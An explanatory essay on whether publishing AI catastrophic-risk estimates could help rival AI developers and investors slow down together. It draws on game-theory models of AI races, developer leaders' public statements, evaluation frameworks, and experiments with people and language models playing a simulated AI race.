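# Publishing AI risk estimates to help developers and investors hold back together

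## What is the proposal, and what must happen for it to work?

Publishing AI risk estimates is a proposed way for rival AI companies and their investors to slow down together. A risk estimate is a probability, rate or graded level of catastrophic harm from AI, given with the method that produced it. Disclosure means publishing the estimate or the evidence for it. The developers are the few companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The hope is that if one developer slows down and cites a published estimate as its reason, its rivals will understand the decision and slow down too.

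In a hypothetical case, a fund owns part of developer A, which competes with developer B. The heads of both developers privately think the chance of a catastrophe is high enough to justify stopping. The fund's manager also thinks so and would rather not pay for the next model. None of the three knows what the other two think. A's head expects that if A stops, B will take its customers and engineers, and the dangerous model will be built anyway. B's head reasons the same way about A, and the manager assumes that some other fund would supply the money. So both developers train their next models, and the fund pays.

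At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that he thought so, and that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. His reason, according to the Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026), was that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Neither company paused after the two men heard each other's preference, so learning that a rival is worried is evidently not enough to bring about a pause.

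Racing means developing AI at full speed, and pacing means deliberately going slower. Restraint is a developer's choice to pace, to pause, or not to release a model. Withdrawal means leaving the race or no longer funding it. A signal is an observable act or statement from which others infer something the sender knows or intends. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, also counts a company's silences and visible inaction as signals.

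### Two games that look alike

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If A and B both race, that is an equilibrium, since a player that stopped alone would fall behind and still live with the danger. Whether mutual restraint is also an equilibrium depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma it is not, because each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a coordination game mutual restraint is an equilibrium, because each player does best by matching what it expects the other to do.

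The size of the risk can determine which game the developers are playing. The table shows developer A's payoffs in a made-up example. It assumes that a catastrophe lowers both developers' payoffs by the same amount, and that the risk is the same whether one or both of them race.

| What A and B do | A's payoff with no risk | With an expected loss of 4 | With an expected loss of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
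| Both restrain | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only A races | 12 | 8 | 2 |
| Only B races | 0 | −4 | −10 |
| Both race | 4 | 0 | −6 |
| Confidence in B's restraint that A needs | None is enough | Above 2/3 | Above 1/3 |

With no risk, racing pays A more in either case (12 against 10, and 4 against 0), so no promise from B could change A's choice. An expected loss of 4 makes racing alone worth less than mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. The last row applies a condition from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Let *p* be the probability A gives to B's restraint. Let *a* be A's payoff when both restrain, *b* when only A does, *c* when only A races and *d* when both race. A should restrain if

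*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

The higher A believes the risk is, the less confident it needs to be in its rival's restraint to hold back itself. But if the rival is certain to race, holding back is never the right choice for A, at least under these assumptions, because A faces the same danger whether or not it races.

A published estimate could therefore help by raising either the loss A expects or *p*. To raise *p*, the estimate should ideally be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. If A secretly obtained B's internal risk report, A would learn that B was worried, but B would still expect A to race. Askell and colleagues argue that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation.

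### The five links

For disclosure to slow both developers, someone must measure the risk, and the developer must publish the figure. Rivals and investors must believe the figure. They must also see the restraint that follows and read it as a response to the figure, and they must find it in their own interest to match that restraint. If each of these five steps independently had a four-in-five chance of success, all five would succeed about one time in three. The result would then be coordinated de-escalation, in which several rivals reduce speed or spending because each expects the others to do so.

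Measurement fails if there is no method that rivals accept. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which makes the probability of catastrophe 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The hard part is choosing the inputs. Gan takes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then reruns the model at 25 percent. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's risk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison of AI to a roll of dice with fixed odds, because the people who build it can change the danger. If he is right, an estimate starts to go out of date as soon as a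 developer acts on it.

Publication can fail even if every developer publishes, because developers can choose what to leave out. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession about them that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Readers who suspect that a company has left something out will also have less trust in what it did publish. Rosenstock argues that a statement of good intentions signals them only if it reliably accompanies good conduct. That depends partly on how easily a company could make the statement without the conduct, and on what it sacrifices by making it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could specify one that a determined company would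 find hard to game. As a remedy, Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a team of outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, verifying its safety practices and reporting incidents, much as some bank supervisors work alongside bank staff. According to thezvi, companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

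From outside, a developer that slows down for safety looks much like one that has run short of chips. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei explained that the company wanted better security and alignment, and said that a security incident was not the cause. Without the explanation, rivals could have taken the delay for a breakdown. News of a stop must also travel quickly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if it travels too slowly, a firm cannot count on its rival to respond in time, and the firms can keep racing indefinitely. A second model, in their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), adds a lag between building a capability and revealing it. The longer the lag, the larger the lead a firm can build before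 its rival responds, and the harder pacing is to sustain.

A rival may read the figure, believe it and see the restraint, yet keep racing because it gains more by racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that in a race already under way, where the winner takes nearly everything, the size of a shared catastrophe does not affect either player's decision. In the table's simpler version, when B races, A is better off by 4 if it races too, whether the expected loss is zero, 4 or 10. Tan contrasts this result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who study the choice before the race begins and find that mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. The disagreement is largely about whether a developer can still affect what its rival does. A developer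 who believes the race will go on regardless has no reason to match a rival's restraint. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, has indicated that he takes part because the race would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

### What a developer can publish

People use "risk estimate" loosely, and the things they mean by it are of very different use to a rival.

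The loosest kind of risk estimate is a person's own probability of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who put it at 20 percent in 2023. It also cites a survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, gave a personal figure above 10 percent, which Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported alongside Amodei's call for a slower pace. Numbers like these usually concern AI as a whole, seldom come with a method that anyone else could rerun, and don't commit the speaker to anything.

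A company's graded risk level, such as "low" or "moderate", rates its own systems. A rival can compare two such grades only if both companies define the words the same way. A low grade for one company's current model is also compatible with a high chance of catastrophe across the industry over ten years, so Hubinger's figure does not necessarily contradict a reassuring company report. The evidence behind a grade may be more useful than the grade itself. thezvi credits the reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and sometimes Google with revealing things that are alarming or that embarrass the companies.

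Test results against a threshold are more concrete. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the capability thresholds that developers use, such as a model's ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or to replicate without human help. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat a test, which they can't do with a hunch. However, a test of a model's abilities doesn't show how well its safeguards work.

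The last kind is a rule for what the company will do at each level. The policies METR examined require stronger protection against model theft, and safety measures for deployment, as a model nears a threshold. Only a rule lets a rival predict restraint before it happens, so only a rule bears directly on *p*. It works best together with test results, because the rival can then check whether the condition has been met and whether the company kept its word. If the company publishes only a probability, the rival can check neither.

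### From a cooperation problem to rules tied to tests

Much of this reasoning goes back to a 2019 paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI. They argued that competition to be first could push each company to invest less in safety than it would prefer, and that market pressure, liability law and regulation were probably weaker checks in AI than in other industries. In their terms, a company cooperates when it keeps up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, even if it competes in everything else. They named five conditions that favour cooperation, each matching a letter in the formula above. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust one another (*p*), gain much from mutual cooperation (*a*), lose little if they cooperate and a rival defects (*b*), gain little by defecting while a rival cooperates (*c*), and expect to suffer if everyone defects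 (*d*).

Their paper recommended openness about beliefs, actions and plans, and did not propose publishing a single risk figure. It preferred that openness increase step by step, so that nobody is ever badly exposed, and warned that distrust can reinforce itself just as trust can. It also acknowledged a weakness in its own model, which assumes that rivals either cooperate or don't, and that they can observe each other's choice perfectly. In practice, there may be no clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

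Later schemes try to draw that line with evaluations. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, but these were unclear enough that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had to examine what they commit each company to do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) borrows a practice from industries such as nuclear power. The developer writes a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. An independent party reviews the argument, and a board or regulator then decides. The AI Futures Project's example goes further by having outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government cap it. Gan reports that this cuts the assumed probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent.

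Developers' proposals differ on who can block a release. The evaluator in OpenAI's 2026 plan cannot, while Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse one, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). By September the four biggest developers had all endorsed a slower pace, within nine hours of one another according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). But Anthropic's only commitment to act alone at that point was to admit evaluators, and Infobae objected that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include a legal power to stop training or deployment when a model's abilities pass set limits without matching safeguards. According to InfoCom, he wants a law because a single company going back on its voluntary commitments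 is enough to endanger the public. Such a power would make the last step, in which rivals match one another's restraint, much less fragile because it would no longer depend on their willingness. It would also make accurate measurement more important, since a wrong figure would bind every developer.

### Speed and capital

Developers decide how much computing power goes into research, when training starts and whether a model is released, while investors decide whether to supply capital and on what terms. An investor who declines to join a new funding round keeps money from the company. Selling existing shares only passes them to another owner, although if the sale lowers the share price, it becomes more expensive for the company to raise money later. Investors also know less than developers, because developers run the tests and investors mostly read the results.

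Developers and investors each limit what the other can do. A developer that slows down needs shareholders who will accept slower growth. Before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points to the tension between calling for a slower pace and seeking investment. Anthropic was then preparing its listing, and xAI, whose leader had just backed Amodei, had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Investors who want the whole industry to slow down could pull their money out of the developer that discloses most, but if a more secretive rival can still raise funds easily, the race continues with the less open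 company in front.

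## Does agreeing that the risk is high stop rivals from racing?

Even if a developer measures the risk well and publishes it, and every rival and investor believes the figure, each developer must still decide whether stopping is in its own interest. A high risk can change that decision, but a lot depends on how far the risk would fall if only one developer stopped.

### A worked example

In a made-up race, developers A and B each choose to race or to pause. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 100 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 50. If both pause, each gets 40 and there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe destroys the prize, and each developer also loses 100. Its probability is *q* if one developer races and 1.5*q* if both do, because two hurried projects have more ways to go wrong than one does.

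A's expected payoffs are:

- 40 if both pause
- 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 100 − 200*q*, if only A races
- −100*q* if only B races
- 50(1 − 1.5*q*) − 100(1.5*q*), or 50 − 225*q*, if both race

If B pauses, A does at least as well by pausing when 40 ≥ 100 − 200*q*, which means *q* is at least 0.30. Mutual pausing is then an equilibrium. If B races, A does better by pausing when −100*q* > 50 − 225*q*, which means *q* is above 0.40. Mutual racing is then no longer an equilibrium.

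| *q* | Both pause | Only A races | Only B races | Both race | A's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 40 | 60 | −20 | 5 | Race, whatever B does |
| 0.35 | 40 | 30 | −35 | −28.75 | Do the same as B |
| 0.50 | 40 | 0 | −50 | −62.5 | Pause, whatever B does |

An estimate that raised both developers' belief in the risk from 0.20 to 0.50 would end this race without either having to trust the other. If their belief rose only to 0.35, the race could continue, because A should then pause only if it thinks B is more than about 38 percent likely to hold back.

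The developers may also keep racing when they expect to lose by it. When *q* is between 0.22 and 0.40, a shared race has a negative expected payoff for each developer but is still an equilibrium. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn find a similar result in a model of competing firms, according to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win.

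Now suppose the probability of catastrophe is *q* whether one developer races or both do. A shared race is worth 50 − 150*q* to A, and pausing while B races is worth −100*q*. If B races, A therefore gains 50(1 − *q*) by racing too. This gain shrinks as *q* rises but never turns negative, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk. Mutual pausing still becomes an equilibrium at *q* = 0.30, because the payoff from racing alone hasn't changed.

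A higher risk estimate still reduces how confident A must be that B will hold back, from about 76 percent at *q* = 0.35 to 38 percent at 0.50 and 4 percent at 0.90.

The two versions differ only in how much danger the second racer adds. If a second racer multiplies the danger by *k*, mutual racing stops being an equilibrium above *q* = 1/(3*k* − 2), which is 0.77 when *k* is 1.1 and 0.25 when *k* is 2. A second project with its own independent chance of causing a catastrophe would nearly double a small risk. The second project adds no danger if the danger comes only from the company that finishes first and its system would be equally unsafe whichever company that is.

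A published risk figure for the whole industry does not show which of these is closer to the truth. A developer considering stopping alone needs to know what the risk would be if it stopped and its rivals continued. None of the kinds of estimate that developers now publish is designed to measure this.

### Why a shared loss can drop out of the decision

The model by Tan arrives at the equal-risk result by another route. It concerns the moment of deployment in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Whoever deploys first is the leader and the other player is the follower. Let *V* be the value of the system, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of deploying it, *S* the follower's share of the benefits and *D* the loss that a catastrophe inflicts on each player. The payoffs are:

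Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A player wants to deploy first once the leader's payoff exceeds the follower's. The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both, so it cancels when the two are set equal, and what remains is

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*).

Above this value each player would rather lead than follow. The size of the catastrophe plays no part in it.

A player with no rival would face a different test, namely whether deploying is worth anything at all. The leader's payoff is positive only when

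*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*),

and this threshold does rise with *D*. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". There, each player deploys to avoid coming second, although it expects to lose by deploying. A larger catastrophe widens the region, because it raises the second threshold and leaves the first where it was.

In an invented example, the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), the deployment cost is 10, the system has a 70 percent chance of being safe, and each player loses 100 in a catastrophe. Players prefer leading to following once the system is worth more than about 14, but the leader expects a net gain only above about 57. If the system is worth 40, the leader expects −12 and the follower −30. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe changes these to −42 and −60. Both players are much worse off, but leading is still better by 18, so they still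 choose to lead.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike keeps the peace and survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero. That payoff has no catastrophe term to cancel the one in the payoff from striking, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, a player that waits can still be harmed if the other player's system fails. Tan therefore expects even a limited AI disaster to change little, since it would leave the prize for winning intact.

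The algebra is right, but it compares only situations in which somebody deploys, leaving out the one in which both players wait. With the numbers above, a player that deploys loses 12, while neither loses anything if both wait. A player confident that its rival would wait should therefore wait too. Waiting would also improve the odds of a safe system, which in Tan's model grow with the time spent on safety research. The cancellation shows only that agreement about the danger cannot stop a player who is sure that the other is about to deploy. Restraint could still be stable between players who expect it of each other. Tan comes close to granting this when he says that reliable monitoring could calm the race while neither side is near deployment, though he expects a sprint at the end.

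Only losses that fall on everyone cancel out. If a regulator made the leader post a bond and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate, that cost would fall on the leader alone and raise its threshold for deploying. In the example, using Tan's weighting by the chance that the system is unsafe, a forfeit of 50 raises the threshold from 14 to about 36. Sharing the benefits also works, because there would be no advantage in being first if the follower received half. A risk estimate neither penalizes the leader nor shares the benefits, although a regulator might need one to set the size of the forfeit.

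### When each side thinks its own system is safer

So far both players have had the same view of how safe a system would be. Tan next supposes that each believes its own system to be safer than its rival's. With a winner-takes-all prize, the advantage of leading becomes

*π*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival)).

The last term is what Tan calls the saviour premium, the benefit a player sees in keeping a more dangerous rival from deploying first. This term brings the cost of catastrophe back into the decision, but a higher cost now makes racing more attractive. Suppose a player thinks its own system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60 percent chance, with a deployment cost of 10. If a catastrophe costs 50, the player wants to lead once the system is worth about 7, half the earlier threshold. If a catastrophe costs 100, it wants to lead even if the system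 is worth nothing to it.

Tan calls this the "Saviour's Trap". The people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. He finds this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. All three have justified taking part by saying that a safer or more trustworthy developer needs to be in the lead. If Tan reads them correctly, developers could agree that AI is very dangerous and still race faster, perhaps even because they agree.

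The trap depends on disagreement, however, because each player believes its own system is the safer one, and they cannot both be right. Published estimates might therefore do more good than the cancellation result suggests. Suppose a trusted comparison found that A's system had a 70 percent chance of being safe and B's had 60 percent. If B accepted this, the last term would be negative for B. In the example where a catastrophe is a loss of 100, B would then want to lead only once its system was worth about 33. A would still have its reason to hurry. Comparable figures for each developer could restrain the less safe one, which a single agreed figure for the whole race could not do. But B would be hard to persuade, because it would have a lot to lose by accepting the comparison.

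### High risk as a coordination problem

A more hopeful account comes from Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Their players are two countries, each of which chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country reaches AGI first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from one half to some smaller number *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. Accelerating against a rival that keeps to the baseline pays when

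(0.5 − *x*) × (first prize − second prize) > *c*.

If the first prize is 100, the second prize is 20 and *x* is 0.25, a country that accelerates alone has an expected gain of 20. If *c* is below 20, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. Above 20, it becomes a coordination game, in which both countries keeping to the baseline is an equilibrium.

The two models agree about what happens once a rival has accelerated, even though this result seems to contradict Tan's. The cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country whose rival has accelerated bears it either way and still gains 20 in expected prize by accelerating too. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium however large *c* is, as in the equal-risk version of the worked example. Abraham and colleagues point out that in all their games a country wants to accelerate if it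 believes its rival will. They conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's pace as well as a shared view of the danger.

The baseline in this model is also a normal pace of development that continues until AGI, rather than a pause. The model therefore shows when countries might refrain from speeding up, but it is less useful for judging whether anyone would stop.

In a second version of the model, countries repeat the choice each round until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary income from AI in the meantime. A distant danger therefore has less effect on their choice. Suppose *c* is 30, which exceeds the gain from accelerating alone by 10. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, accelerating alone must bring in at least 10 more per round in ordinary income before it becomes tempting. If the chance is 10 percent, about 1.1 more is enough. Two companies could fully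 agree that AGI would be dangerous and still give more weight to next year's sales if they thought AGI was far off.

When the countries interact repeatedly, each can also hold back as long as the other does and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other defects. This threat works only if each can see what the other is doing, a condition that Fudenberg and Koh study in more detail.

### Four possible worlds

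Agreement on a high enough danger can rule out mutual racing altogether in the model of Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states can race towards artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work, or pause to make it safe. The model assigns a value of 1 to winning safely and a cost *C* to losing control. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, and a winner that paused has none. The outcome also depends on how far ahead the leading state is, how much the loser misses out on, and how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues find four possible worlds:

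- In **Safe Harmony**, the cost of losing control is so high that both states pause.
- In **Preemption**, it is low enough that both race. This is most likely when the two are nearly level.
- In **Trust**, each will pause if the other does, and race if the other races.
- In **Subversion**, the leading state pauses, and the one behind races to overtake it.

Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, mutual pausing between two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race becomes stable once *C* passes about 1.6, and mutual racing stays stable until *C* passes about 8.9. These figures are for a 15 percent risk from racing and the low level of uncertainty in their first illustration. The world of Trust lies between the two thresholds, where losing control would be several times worse than winning would be good and the states may still race. If racing carried a 30 percent risk instead, with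 no change in speed, the thresholds would fall to about 0.3 and 3.1. A higher risk estimate could therefore move two states from Preemption to Trust, or from Trust to Safe Harmony, depending on how bad they think losing control would be.

Subversion requires a clear leader. If one state would win 88 percent of the time when both race or both pause, subversion occurs for values of *C* from about 1.4 to 3.6. In that range, a credible warning would persuade the leader to pause and give the laggard a chance to race ahead.

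Mutual racing can stop being an equilibrium in this model because one state's pause lowers the risk even if the other keeps racing. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent. If one of two equal states pauses, it still has an 18 percent chance of winning, and would then win safely, so the overall risk falls to about 12 percent. The 18 percent figure is generous, since a company that really stopped training new models would be unlikely to finish first. If a paused state had no chance of winning, pausing alone would not reduce the risk, and mutual racing would remain an equilibrium however bad a catastrophe would be.

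Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see losing control as more harmful, and that a stable pause may therefore be closer than many assume. They cite opinion polls, expert statements, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The evidence shows growing concern, but *C* is measured relative to the value of winning, which may have grown just as fast.

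### The assumptions that divide the models

| Model | Does the danger fall if one player stops? | Can mutual restraint be stable? | Can high risk rule out mutual racing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, equal safety | No | Not considered, since the race is under way | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | No | Yes, if the danger outweighs the gain from accelerating alone | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Yes, at a moderate cost of losing control | Yes, at a high cost |

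The situation of real developers falls somewhere between the race under way that Tan describes and the choice before a race that Abraham and colleagues study. Developers are already racing, but they choose again with every training run and release, and a rival's next choice is not fixed in advance.

Unlike the other two models, Roussel and colleagues' model lets one player's pause reduce the shared danger. Abraham and colleagues list their own assumption on this point among those that could change their results. In all three models, a smaller gap between what the winner and loser get makes restraint easier, whatever anyone believes about the risk.

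All three describe two players, which are mostly meant to be states. A race between several companies could be harder to stop. In the model that UChicago Harris describes, each additional firm leads the others to shift resources from safety to speed, which makes a catastrophe more likely.

### What people do when they know the risk

Experimenters can fix the risk and tell every player what it is, which removes doubt about the estimate. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) did this with a danger that threatened a whole group, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of the experiment, describes the design. Six players each received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If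 the fund reached €120, the players kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the version.

At a 90 percent risk of loss, a player who gives a fair share of €20 in a successful group keeps €20, while a player in a group where nobody gives can expect to keep €4. At 50 percent, both can expect €20, and at 10 percent, a player in a group where nobody gives can expect €36. Even at 90 percent, though, no player can reach the target alone, because each can give at most €40 in total. The 90 percent version is therefore a coordination game, in which giving makes sense only if the others give too.

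Only about half of the groups reached the target even when the risk was 90 percent, and across all versions most groups failed. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, contributions rose when the risk was high, but many groups narrowly missed the target, so their members paid for protection they did not get. All of the players knew the exact risk, but they did not know how much the other five would give.

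A more recent experiment, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired people recruited online as rival companies in an AI race. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them. A winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

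Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each over a race of average length. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 each at the lowest maximum risk, 27 at the middle one (60 percent) and 7 at the highest (90 percent). Yet players chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time at the lowest maximum, 55.8 percent at the middle one and 56.4 percent at the highest. Raising the maximum from 60 to 90 percent made no measurable difference, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that it would.

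Even the drop from 64 to 56 percent is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, and 69 percent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 percent of players in the 60 percent version. When the analysis adjusts for such differences, the effect of the risk level is no longer statistically significant.

The rival's last move mattered more. In the simpler of the main analyses, the odds that a player chose Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had done so. Being behind also seemed to encourage Unsafe play, as the paper's title suggests, but that result was significant in only one of the two most detailed versions of the analysis. The finding about the rival's move was weaker, and narrowly missed significance, in another analysis that allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. The researchers caution that the results don't prove that one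 player's move caused the other's.

These percentages should not be read as forecasts for AI developers, because the stakes were a few pounds and the players could not talk or make promises. The risk was also private, since a setback hurt only the winner who suffered it. On Tan's reasoning, a private loss does not cancel out, so the experiment should have been a favourable test of high risk as a deterrent. It is therefore discouraging that people barely responded to the risk. However, the players could lower their own risk gradually by choosing Safe more often, while a developer may have to choose between staying in the race and leaving it.

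Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared the results with a simulation in which higher-earning strategies spread through a population. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk.

| Maximum risk | People | Simulation | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
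| 10 percent | 64.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.3 | 57.7 |
| 60 percent | 55.8 | 98.0 | 72.3 | 80.1 | 15.1 | 49.6 |
| 90 percent | 56.4 | 1.9 | 53.9 | 69.9 | 14.5 | 56.7 |

In the simulation, players almost always race until the risk is very high, and then almost all stop. People did not switch this sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came closest, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Google's Gemini models became gradually more cautious as the risk rose, while OpenAI's two small GPT models hardly reacted or reacted inconsistently. People also varied far more from one another than repeated runs of any one language model did.

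These results reveal little about how well the language models understood the danger, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. Instructions could also affect play more than the stated risk did. For GPT-5 nano, raising the maximum risk from 10 to 90 percent changed the rate of Unsafe play by about 2 percentage points, while changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-seeking changed it by about 50 points.

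## What changes when an estimate is public and not only known privately?

In the worked example, where the risk is 0.35, developer A should pause only if *p*, the chance that B pauses, is above 38 percent. If a second racer adds no danger, *p* must be above 76 percent. Both developers can therefore accept the 0.35 estimate and still race, because neither is confident enough that the other will pause. A private estimate changes only A's view of the danger, but publishing it can also raise *p*.

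### Why private confirmation may not be enough

Developers could try to get the same result through private talks, in which A shares its estimate and B confirms that it has understood. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) describes a case in which two players cannot coordinate, however many such confirmations they exchange. The version below uses the developers' payoffs and takes its starting odds from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

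The risk is either 0.20 or 0.35, and at 0.20 racing is best whatever the rival does. The lower figure has a 51 percent chance of being true, and only A learns which is true. If the risk is 0.35, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer automatically confirms it, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of going missing, and the exchange ends when one does. Each developer sees only how many messages its own computer has sent. Suppose a second racer adds no danger, so that each developer needs to be 76 percent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself.

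1. If A's computer sent nothing, the risk is 0.20 and A races.
2. If B received nothing, either the risk is 0.20 or A's first message went missing. The lower risk is about 99 percent likely, and A would then be racing, so B races.
3. If A sent one message and heard nothing back, either the message or B's reply went missing. The message is slightly more likely to be the one that failed, because B could reply only if it arrived. In that case B received nothing and races. A can therefore be at most 49.75 percent sure that B will pause, so A races.
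4. If B received one message, replied and heard no more, either its reply or A's next message went missing. The reply is again slightly more likely, and A would then be in the position of step 3 and would race. So B races.

The same argument applies however many messages are sent. When the risk is 0.35, the computers send about a hundred messages on average before one fails. Each developer then knows that the other knows that it knows, dozens of levels deep, and both still race. If the figure were common knowledge, mutual pausing would be an equilibrium.

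The result depends on how sure a developer must be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. In the version where a second racer adds danger, A needs to be only 38 percent sure, so its 49.75 percent at step 3 is enough and the chain breaks. Private confirmation fails when the required confidence is above about 50 percent, which happens when a developer loses more by pausing alone than it gains by pausing together with its rival.

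*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, finds that the result survives more realistic timing and extends to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. The result may also survive when players choose whether to communicate, as real executives do, instead of leaving their confirmations to a computer.

A message to both developers at once works much better. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator writes to both developers when the risk is 0.35, and each message has a separate 1 percent chance of failing. A developer that receives the message can be 99 percent sure that its rival did too, which is more than enough if each expects the other to pause on receiving it. Even with a 20 percent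 failure rate, it would be 80 percent sure, still above the 76 percent it needs. A published estimate resembles the mediator's message, provided that each developer is confident the other has read it and takes it seriously.

### When every developer has its own reading

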